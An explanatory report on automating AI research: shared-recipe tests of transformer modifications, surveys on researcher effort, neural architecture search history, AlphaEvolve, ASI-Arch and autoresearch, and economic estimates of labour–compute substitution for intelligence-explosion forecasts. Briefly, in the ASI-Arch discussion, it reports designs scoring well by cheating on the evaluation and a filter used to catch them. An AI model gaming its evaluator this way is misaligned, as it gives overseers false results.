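Tuning every design separately takes a lot of compute, so larger comparisons often train all of them with the same training settings. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in a shared codebase, on models of about 220 million parameters. For most of them, the gains their inventors had reported either disappeared or were no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

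Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the unmodified baseline three times to measure how much scores vary by chance, and averaged accuracy over twelve tests. Six modifications scored clearly better than the baseline, six clearly worse, and seven about the same. With 19 comparisons, a few are likely to look good by luck, and only two improvements remained clear after correcting for this. The better of the two, a small change to attention called Softpick, raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 49.2%. All three attempts to train a model with the other at 3 billion parameters failed.

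Unlike an inventor's own comparison, these shared-recipe studies are biased against the modification. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the recipe for each modification, so their results would underrate a design that needs a different learning rate. They acknowledge that the designs that failed at 3 billion parameters might have worked with a better recipe. A null result under a shared recipe shows that a modification isn't an easy improvement, but not that it has no value.

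### What shrinking gains mean for the human share

Suppose a new architecture seems to be 1.5 times as efficient as the old one. Another team then tunes the old architecture properly, which makes it 1.3 times as efficient as before. The new architecture's real advantage is 1.5 / 1.3, or about 1.15×. On a log scale, roughly two thirds of the apparent improvement came from tuning.

A laboratory that moved from the badly tuned old model to the well-tuned new one did become 1.5 times as efficient, and an estimate of overall software progress should include the whole gain. But some of the credit belongs to tuning. Part of the human effort behind the advance went into finding better settings for existing ideas, and Melis and his co-authors had a program do most of that work. People still chose which settings the program could vary, and over what range.

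The boundary between tuning and invention can also be hard to draw. The Chinchilla rule, the second-largest item in the MIT team's breakdown, is tuning in that it introduced no new component and developers use it to set two numbers, the size of the network and the amount of text, for a given budget. But it took new scaling experiments to discover that the accepted Kaplan rule was wrong, and a program told to follow that rule would not have tested it.

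Unequal tuning could also distort the largest item. The MIT team based its LSTM on the recipe from Melis and his co-authors, which suits small datasets, and found that one part of it, dropout, did harm on web text. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. There may be more improvements like this to find, because hardly anyone has studied how to scale up LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning how to scale transformers. The MIT team concedes that thorough tuning at every size could narrow the gap between the two. The 352× would then partly reflect the extra work that went into tuning transformers.

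### Asking researchers about a decade with less effort

None of these experiments varies the number of researchers. The research group AI Impacts has tried to fill this gap by asking people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), participants had to imagine that "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research" over the past decade, for instance 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. They then estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected. Other questions halved other inputs. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) had used the same wording, with 71 answers to the question about researchers. The median answers were:

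| Input | Progress lost, 2016 | Progress lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the work on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half the fall in computing costs, on a log scale | 50% | 60% |

In both years, the typical respondent thought that losing half the researchers would have done less damage than any other change on the list. Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the questions to a larger group in 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents again thought that computing costs mattered most, and that researcher effort and progress in algorithms mattered least.

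If progress is roughly proportional to researcher effort raised to some power, the 2022 median of a 25% loss in progress when effort halves implies a power of about 0.4. Doubling the number of researchers would then increase progress by a third. This fits the common experience that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

However, the formula shouldn't be given much weight. Individual answers varied widely, and Grace and colleagues took the suspiciously large number of answers of exactly 0% and 100% as a sign that some people had misunderstood the questions. AI Impacts also didn't specify whether the remaining 500 researchers would have had the same total compute, and so twice as much each. The 2022 medians add up to 220%, even though each input is only halved, because the inputs overlap. For example, fewer researchers would also have meant less progress in algorithms. The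 25% therefore can't be used as the human share of past output, and we can't infer what would happen with no researchers from opinions about halving their number.

### Labour missing from all of these estimates

Ablations and tuning studies examine published ideas, mostly ones that worked. If a team spent a year on 20 ideas and one made training 1.5 times as efficient, an ablation would attribute the whole 1.5× gain to that idea and omit the other 19. Yet those 19 would have taken most of the year's labour and probably most of the experiment compute. An AI system that replaced the team would have to either work through a similar number of failures or be better at predicting which ideas will fail.

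The shared-recipe studies show part of this hidden work. Zhao and colleagues tested 19 published modifications, and only Softpick both passed the strict test at 1.2 billion parameters and trained stably at 3 billion. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many other ideas researchers dropped before publication, or how long they spent on them.

Ablating an invention such as the transformer also can't show how long the field would have waited for it without its inventors, since somebody else might have had the same idea a few months later. While Melis and his co-authors were retuning the LSTM, for example, another group was independently doing much the same and reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank, slightly better than their 58.3. If only one of the teams had done this work, the field would have lost very little.

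Finally, compute-equivalent gains leave out work that saves something other than arithmetic. FlashAttention makes attention run faster on the same chips without reducing the number of operations, so it doesn't count on this measure. Neither does software that spreads a training run over thousands of chips. RMSNorm's 1.09× gain doesn't reflect that it also makes training more reliable. Debugging took up much of the time of the researchers Owen interviewed, and every successful experiment depended on it, but it isn't counted as an innovation.

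## Learning from earlier attempts to automate architecture and hyperparameter search

Programs took over some research work long before AI systems could write code. They have tuned hyperparameters for many years, and in 2016 a program designed network architectures that could compete with the best ones designed by people. Forecasters can treat this history as a kind of experiment in which a program takes over one research task while people keep doing the others.

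### Search spaces, strategies and scores

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides architecture search into three parts: a search space, a strategy for exploring it, and a way of scoring candidates.

The search space is the set of designs that the program may try. One of the spaces they used describes a small component of a language model with eight nodes. Each node takes its input from any earlier point in the component and applies one of four operations to it. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, so the space contains

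(1 × 2 × … × 8) × 4^8 ≈ 2.6 billion designs.

The strategy determines which of these to try next. Common ones include:

- Random search, which picks every option by chance. This works better than it sounds. Sixty random trials have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one design from the best 5% of the space, however large the space is.
- Bayesian optimisation, which makes use of earlier results. A statistical model predicts the score of untried designs and how uncertain each prediction is. The program tries a design that looks either good or very uncertain, refits the model with the new result, and repeats.
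- Evolutionary search, which makes small changes to the best designs so far and keeps the changes that help.

None of these can make up for a badly chosen search space. Even the best 5% of a space may be poor if the people who defined it left out the good designs.

Scoring uses most of the compute, because the obvious way to score a design is to train it. Early stopping avoids much of this training. Suppose a program trains 256 designs for one pass through the data, then the best quarter for 4 passes, the best quarter of those for 16, and so on until a single design gets 256 passes. Each of the five rounds takes 256 passes, so the total is 1,280, compared with 65,536 for training every design in full. Weight sharing uses even less compute. The program trains one large network that contains all the designs as parts, and scores each design with the parameters it shares with the others. On Penn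 Treebank, Li and Talwalkar put the time per design at 12 hours on one GPU (the type of chip that does most AI training) with full training, 9 minutes with early stopping and 12 seconds with weight sharing.

Scores taken early in training can be misleading, however. Li and Talwalkar compared four image-recognition designs, and the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the training data had the highest error after 600.

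### Zoph and Le's architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) made architecture search a mainstream research topic. Zoph and Le trained a small neural network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks one choice at a time. For each layer of an image-recognition network, it chose the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors) from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and their number from 24, 36, 48 or 64. Another program then built and trained the network and measured its accuracy on images not used in training.

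That accuracy was the basis for a reward, *R*. The controller's parameters then changed in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *P*(choices),

where *P* is the probability that the controller had given to those choices, ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and *b* is a running average of earlier accuracies. Choices that led to an above-average network became more likely, and the others less likely.

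The search on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, trained 12,800 networks using 800 GPUs at once. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, Zoph and Le used them for three to four weeks. That is about 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days, or roughly 50 years on one GPU.

The search on its own only reached an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which increased the network from 7 million to 37 million parameters and reduced the error to 3.65%. This was slightly better than the 3.74% of a similar human-designed network called DenseNet, though another version of DenseNet reached 3.46%.

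The researchers also helped by fixing the positions of two layers that shrink the image, making the controller design layers in blocks of three, and tuning the learning rate and other settings after the search. Giving the controller more freedom did not always improve the results. When it could also choose how far each filter moves between positions, the best network's error rose from 5.50% to 6.01%, because the larger space was harder to search.

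### Cheaper methods and the comparison with random search

Within two years, researchers had found ways to run these searches with far less computation. DARTS, a method from 2018, uses weight sharing and replaces each choice between options with an adjustable mixture of them all. Ordinary training adjusts the proportions along with the parameters, and DARTS then keeps the option with the largest proportion in each mixture.

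Li and Talwalkar asked how much the clever strategies contributed. Earlier papers had compared themselves with random search, but on tiny samples of between 1 and 24 designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS, which was enough to test over 700 designs with early stopping, and also ran a version with weight sharing. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Search cost (GPU-days) | Average error |
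|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A (reinforcement learning) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

Li and Talwalkar found that DARTS was only slightly better than random search. Six runs of random search with weight sharing gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, so luck mattered about as much as the choice between the two strategies. On Penn Treebank, one run of random search with weight sharing reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than the published 55.7 for DARTS, but a second run was worse, at 56.5. A hand-designed model did better than both methods, with a perplexity of 54.4. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of 12 recent papers on architecture search had published everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

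Architecture search produced good networks. AmoebaNet-B had about the same error as a hand-designed network with nine times as many parameters. But the people who designed the search spaces deserve much of the credit. In one test, the best of 24 random designs from the DARTS space had an average error of 3.29%. Zoph and Le had trained 12,800 networks from their older space and ended with an error of 3.65%. Better training recipes explain some of this difference, but the newer space also contained many good designs and few bad ones, because people had built it from components they already knew worked.

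### Replacing expertise with 100 times more compute

In March 2018 Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, suggested in a keynote that Google might one day replace machine learning expertise with 100 times more computing power. His only example was neural architecture search.

Rachel Thomas, who taught a free course on deep learning, published several objections later that year. Thomas had counted more than 30 steps in a machine learning project. Choosing a model is only one of them, and Thomas considered cleaning data and training models more time-consuming. Most practitioners also don't need a new architecture for each problem, since they can adapt an existing one. Thomas thought Google's focus on huge computations had probably left efficient methods, such as DARTS, under-explored. Thomas also preferred tools that help people work faster, such as a chart for choosing a good learning rate.

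The point about reusing architectures applies less to frontier laboratories, which design new networks and can spread the cost of a search over a very large training run. The point about the other steps applies to them too.

Dean's suggestion doesn't specify what the factor of 100 multiplies. One natural baseline is the compute needed to train a single candidate. A short training run on CIFAR-10 took about 4 GPU-hours, so NASNet's 2,000 GPU-days equal about 12,000 such runs, and the 10 GPU-days for DARTS equal about 60. Dean's factor of 100 lies between these figures, which are rough because the chips differed.

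The history therefore doesn't support a fixed exchange rate between labour and compute. The compute needed to automate the same task fell about 200-fold because human researchers found better ways to search. They used labour to save compute, whereas Dean had in mind using compute to save labour. The compute figures also cover only choosing a design from a space that people had already prepared. Nobody measured how many hours that preparation took, so even for this one task we don't know how much labour was saved.

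Extra compute could not substitute for work outside the search space. Zoph and Le's spaces contained convolutions (the filters described above) and simple recurrent cells, but no attention. The transformer, which came out the year after their paper, was not in those spaces, so no amount of extra compute would have found it.

The transformer also made architecture search less useful, because choosing an architecture had become a smaller part of the work by the time programs could do it well. *Rethink the Future of AutoML*, an essay on the field's decline, describes a golden age around 2018, when some of the networks found by search, such as MobileNet-V3, went into practical use. Transformers then replaced the many competing designs with one fairly uniform structure with few settings to tune. They also needed so much training that testing thousands of candidates became impractical, and their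 performance depended more on data than on small differences in structure.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Language models removed one restriction of the older methods, since a program that writes code doesn't need a fixed menu of options. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that applies evolutionary search to code. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The system takes promising programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
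2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program.
4. The best programs go back into the database.

AlphaEvolve made one kernel, a low-level routine for multiplying matrices, 23% faster. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. If the kernel became 1.23 times as fast, it must have taken up a fraction *f* of training time such that

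*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01,

which gives *f* ≈ 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. A 1% saving is worth a lot on a training run of that size, but it is a very small step compared with software progress of 3× a year.

The saving in labour was larger. Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments, where experts had needed weeks. It doesn't say how much compute the experiments used, so this result doesn't show how much compute replaces a given amount of expert labour either.

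*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that people supplied AlphaEvolve with instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. People also decided where to use the system. Alexander Novikov, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact.

How long it takes to set up an experiment depends on the problem. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and set up most of the experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes users who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. They often noticed what was missing from their instructions only after seeing the first results.

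### ASI-Arch and its disputed claims

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to architecture in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-Arch, searches for better forms of linear attention, a kind of attention whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. One language-model agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains and tests it, and a third analyses the result for the next round.

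ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. Of the designs it tested, 1,350 passed the first filters by beating DeltaNet, an existing human design. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at 340 million parameters, counted 105 of them as state of the art, and trained the best five at 1.3 billion. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The abstract of the first version called this the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared the designs to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. It also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of record-setting designs had grown steadily with compute. Sceptical readers replied that the designs all performed about equally well and that the top scores were probably due to luck. The current version makes more modest claims.

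Of the retested designs, 70% succeeded again at a larger size, so luck alone doesn't explain the results well. The gains are small, though. The best design scored 0.97 percentage points above DeltaNet on average, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design. Most of the best design's gain came from the tests that had guided the search, where it gained 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 on six new tests.

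All the models in the comparison also trained on the same amount of text, rather than for the same computing time. The five designs trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more text.

The scaling law counts designs that beat a fixed standard, so it doesn't show that designs improve with more compute. If one in every 17 attempts beats that standard, the count rises steadily with compute even if the designs never get better. A forecaster needs to know how fast the best design improves.

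People supplied the research question, the baseline, the scoring formula and a knowledge base of about 150 entries taken from 100 human-written papers. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each design idea, it attributed 52% to those papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original invention. Among the 105 best designs, the share attributed to original invention was 7%. The team later had an AI system prepare the knowledge base and got a similar result, which suggests that AI can do that step too, although people had written the papers. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a follow-up, extends the approach to training data and training algorithms and starts its architecture search from about the same number of entries.

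In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues published a more careful search, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave sixteen AI agents a budget of 80 research rounds, matched the training compute of all designs, and rejected any that took over 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline. The best design beat the baseline in every category of test, including at 1.3 billion parameters.

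Eighty rounds are far fewer than 1,773, but each full trial used roughly 100 times as much compute, so the search as a whole didn't use less. Liu and colleagues also chose the baseline, the budget, the scoring formula and a scientific background for each agent. When the formula rewarded only better text prediction, the agents' improvements carried over less reliably to other tests.

### Autoresearch and classical tuning

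The simplest of these systems is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy (2026) released in March. An AI agent edits the training code of a small version of nanochat, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, and tries again. A person writes a file of plain-English instructions on what to explore and which limits to respect, but doesn't touch the code. Data Science Dojo reports that Karpathy let the agent run for two days on code he had already refined by hand. The agent ran about 700 experiments, of which around 20 (about 3%) produced real improvements.

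Hyperparameter search may not need a language model. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods the same task and 24 hours of GPU time each, and ran each method three times. The score is in bits per byte, which measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
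| Starting settings | 0.991 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing code (small open model) | 0.9814 |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 0.9768 |
| Classical method combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE, a method from 2011, did as well as an agent using one of the strongest models of early 2026. Scores varied by 0.002 or more between runs, so the difference between TPE and the agent is not meaningful. The combined method did best. A program extracted the 14 settings for the classical methods from Karpathy's code, but people still chose the range for each one.

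Seven months later, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different ranking. The paper adapted Karpathy's setup to nine goals, such as a smaller model, less memory or a shorter training time, and required text prediction to stay above a minimum quality. TPE came last among the seven methods tested with Claude Opus 5. It cut the time needed to reach the required quality from 600 seconds to 510, while the best agent cut it to 210. Agents also shrank the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million, compared with 26 million for TPE.

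Better models are only part of the reason. TPE could adjust only a fixed list of settings, whereas several of the new goals rewarded changes to the program's structure. One agent reused the same layer several times to save parameters, an idea that human researchers were also exploring. The minimum quality required was also slightly below the starting program's, which left room for savings. As in Li and Talwalkar's study, a simple method did surprisingly well. An agent that tried one change at a time came second overall, ahead of several more elaborate systems.

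Chen and colleagues still chose the nine goals, the quality threshold, the resource limits and the starting program. But they also gave the agents' discoveries to a new search, which combined them into a model that was better than the original and nearly the same size. Choosing which earlier results to build on is part of a researcher's job, and here an AI system did it to meet a goal that people set.

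### How the limit moves to the next task

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days, 20 of them spent on tuning. A new tool reduces the tuning to 2 days, but somebody now needs 8 days to define the search space, write the scoring program and check the winning designs. The project takes

80 + 2 + 8 = 90 days.

Tuning has fallen from 20% of the work to about 2%, but research is only 1.11 times as fast as before. Amdahl's law explains part of this, since the other 80 days of work haven't changed. The new work also takes up almost half of the 18 days that the tool saved. Without the new work, research would be 1.22 times as fast.

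The figure of 8 days is invented, but these systems do create new work for people. AlphaEvolve's users had to work out their constraints, and Xu and colleagues had to guard against designs that scored well by cheating. Their system automatically discarded any model whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline, since a loss that low probably meant the model had access to the words it was supposed to predict.

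Older tools could not take over this new work. Zoph and Le's controller could not design its own search space, so people had to do it and became the bottleneck again. Language models can write code, summarise papers and combine earlier findings, so they may take over the next task too. The history of architecture search is therefore a good guide to what happens when AI automates one task at a time, but a poorer guide to systems that can do most tasks.

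## Estimating how far research labour can replace experiment compute

If AI systems did most research tasks, the speed of research would depend on how well their extra labour made up for a fixed amount of experiment compute. Forecasts differ more on this step than on any other. With ten times the labour and the same compute, research might go no faster or nearly five times as fast.

### A formula for combining labour and compute

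Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

*R* = (*a* · *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) · *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

Here *R* is research output per month, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. All three are relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight *a* is the importance of compute at the start: 1% more compute raises output by *a*%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − *a*)%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, determines what happens further from the starting point:

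- Near 0, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and wheels. Output depends on whichever is scarcer.
- Below 1, they are complements. Extra labour helps, but with compute fixed at 1, output can never exceed *a*^(1/*ρ*).
- At exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. There is no ceiling, but each doubling of labour adds less than a doubling of output.
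- Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour could eventually produce research with no experiments at all.

Suppose labour rises tenfold, experiment compute stays fixed and the weights are equal (*a* = 0.5). At an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1, so

*R* = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

Even with unlimited labour the second term only falls to zero, which gives 1/0.5 = 2. Other elasticities give these results:

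| Elasticity | Output with 10× labour | Output with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1× (no change) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | None |

Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58 changes the result by a factor of 2.5 if labour rises tenfold, and by a factor of 165 if it rises a thousandfold. A poor estimate of the elasticity therefore matters much less in a forecast of the first year or two of automation than in a forecast of later years.

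The formula assumes that ten researchers supply ten times the labour of one, but in practice they duplicate some of one another's work. It also gives the pace at a single moment, so it doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find or better AI adding more labour.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

No laboratory has multiplied its researchers while holding its compute fixed, so estimates of the elasticity must rely on indirect evidence. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024.

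Compute became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers. A laboratory that wants to do a given amount of research at the lowest cost will respond by using more compute per person. How much more depends on the elasticity:

ln(*K* / *H*) = *σ* · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Here *H* is the number of staff. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the elasticity is 2, compute per person should rise fourfold. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, with a separate constant for each laboratory.

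The data involved a lot of guesswork. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Some wages came from financial statements and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and Glassdoor. To look up chip rental prices, Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each laboratory was using. Their only source for experiment compute was a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four laboratories in every year.

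The fit gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then changed the compute input to account for the growth of frontier models, since an experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 may be far too small in 2024. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This added training compute as a variable in the regression, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity has no meaning in the formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without more near-frontier experiments.

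| Data | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main result, but the raw-compute estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1. Neither it nor the estimate of 1.49 differs from 1 by more than about one standard error.

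### Why the estimates diverge

The same historical data can produce both answers. In an invented example, compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a laboratory's research compute per person rises 100-fold. That increase is the square of the tenfold change in relative prices, so the elasticity of substitution is 2.

Suppose also that the largest training run has grown 100-fold over the same period. An experiment at 1% of that size now needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The laboratory still runs the same number of these experiments per person despite the tenfold price rise, as if it could not replace them with labour, so the elasticity is 0.

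Choosing between the two versions therefore means deciding whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or experiments of a certain size relative to the frontier. Whitfill and Wu note that adding training compute to the regression drastically changes the elasticity, which it shouldn't do if the raw-compute version is right.

The fixed 1:3 ratio makes that test weaker than it looks. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, as part of the dependent variable. This helps explain why the near-frontier version accounts for 98% of the variation. Its elasticity reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices after controlling for training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could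 be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed much.

Later figures cast doubt on the ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments in a broad sense. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using evidence from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu count synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, so part of the gap is a matter of definition. An error in the ratio would bias both estimates only if it changed over time, because the constant in the regression would absorb an error that was the same factor every year. Nobody has published enough data to check whether the error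 changed.

Another reason for caution about using either number in a forecast is that the data hardly cover the kind of change automation would bring. Compute per researcher rose from 2014 to 2024, whereas automation would mean far more labour for each unit of compute. The forecast therefore assumes that the formula also holds when the ratio moves in that direction. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

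### The share of compute in research spending

The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, *a*. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1/*a*, so it falls from 2 to 1.5 if *a* is two thirds instead of half. If a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals its weight, so compute's share of spending is a useful guide to *a*.

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied deep learning research on two tasks, image classification and object detection, using 136 models published between 2012 and 2021. They measured output by how much each model improved on the accepted baseline. The inputs were the model's compute and the "human capital" of its authors. They estimated the latter from publication records, using a neural network trained to predict citations and journal quality.

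Across both tasks, a 1% increase in compute was associated with about 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and a 1% increase in human capital with about 0.28–0.30%. Compute accounted for 29–44% of the combined effect, depending on the task and the version of the model. A cost-minimising research group would spend that share of its budget on compute. In other American science and engineering, equipment generally accounts for less than 20% of research spending.

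Besiroglu and colleagues assumed an elasticity of 1, then tested the assumption and got estimates tightly clustered around 1. This is the only direct estimate between Whitfill and Wu's two results, but it concerns a different kind of compute, because the dataset records the compute used by the published model and leaves out the failed experiments before it. The estimate also mixes the benefits of scale with the benefits of research, since a larger network that scores better counts as more research output even if it contains no new idea. The test used an approximation that works best near 1, so it is less reliable for detecting values far from 1.

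The compute share at frontier laboratories is probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would leave up to two thirds for compute. Newer figures are hard to find. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

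With an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour speeds up research 4.5 times if compute has 35% of the weight, but only 2.2 times if it has two thirds.

### The case for a compute limit

The argument for a low elasticity of substitution is that researchers need to train models to find out what works. Better planning can avoid wasted runs, but it stops helping once every run is well chosen. As the easy ideas run out, later ones also take more experiments to find.

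Some of those experiments also need to be large. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* summarises University of Chicago research which found that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. This is consistent with the compute-dependent innovations described earlier.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the limit using a study of American manufacturing, which found an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. If AI research were similar, a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute could progress only about five times as fast. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), rounds slightly differently and gets six. Other economic estimates of the elasticity that Davidson mentions range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which imply maximum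 speed-ups of about 2 to 100 times.

### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks these figures are a weak guide to AI research. The studies behind them usually compare situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also mostly measure what happens within a year or so. Given more time, companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and longer-run estimates tend to be closer to 1. A factory might need decades to reorganise, but Davidson suggests fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

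The economic studies also count workers without accounting for how good they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. If that is right, better researchers make much more progress with the same compute. But the estimate comes from a small sample and concerns a hypothetical company.

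Davidson's most important reply is that researchers ultimately need experiments rather than compute. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the input that the argument treats as fixed would grow along with the labour. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that these don't need less compute if the laboratory uses the efficiency gains to make its frontier models more capable. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet software progress hasn't slowed.

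This is good evidence against a strict limit, in which progress depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence against a low elasticity, because the number of researchers grew too, and a sceptic can credit them with some of the steady progress. The argument also treats the world's compute as one pool, but a laboratory that increases its total spending along with its largest training run can keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments.

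Davidson also finds the implied maximum speeds hard to believe. With unlimited AI researchers of the highest possible ability, a laboratory could improve every part of its software, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small experiments. It could also do more of the work that needs few large experiments, such as improving the software around a finished model. A washing machine factory has few of these options. Davidson therefore considers a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible, and is doubtful about anything below 30 times. But this argument rejects estimates of the elasticity on the strength of a judgement about the maximum speed, and that judgement comes from Davidson's own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

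Davidson prefers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He considers the difference between the results at these two values minor until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, although in the table above they already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold. Allowing for a possible compute limit, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

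### Laboratories with fewer and slower researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that a low ceiling on the speed-up from extra labour treats today's staffing as special. In the table above, at an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights, ten times the labour makes research 1.8 times as fast, but a tenth of the labour makes it 5.5 times slower. Forecasters in that smaller laboratory could use the same elasticity and equal weights to conclude that extra labour could at most double their pace. They would be wrong, since today's laboratories are 5.5 times as fast as theirs.

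*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* turns this objection into a comparison of three imaginary companies, all with the same total compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Typical of a frontier company | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best |
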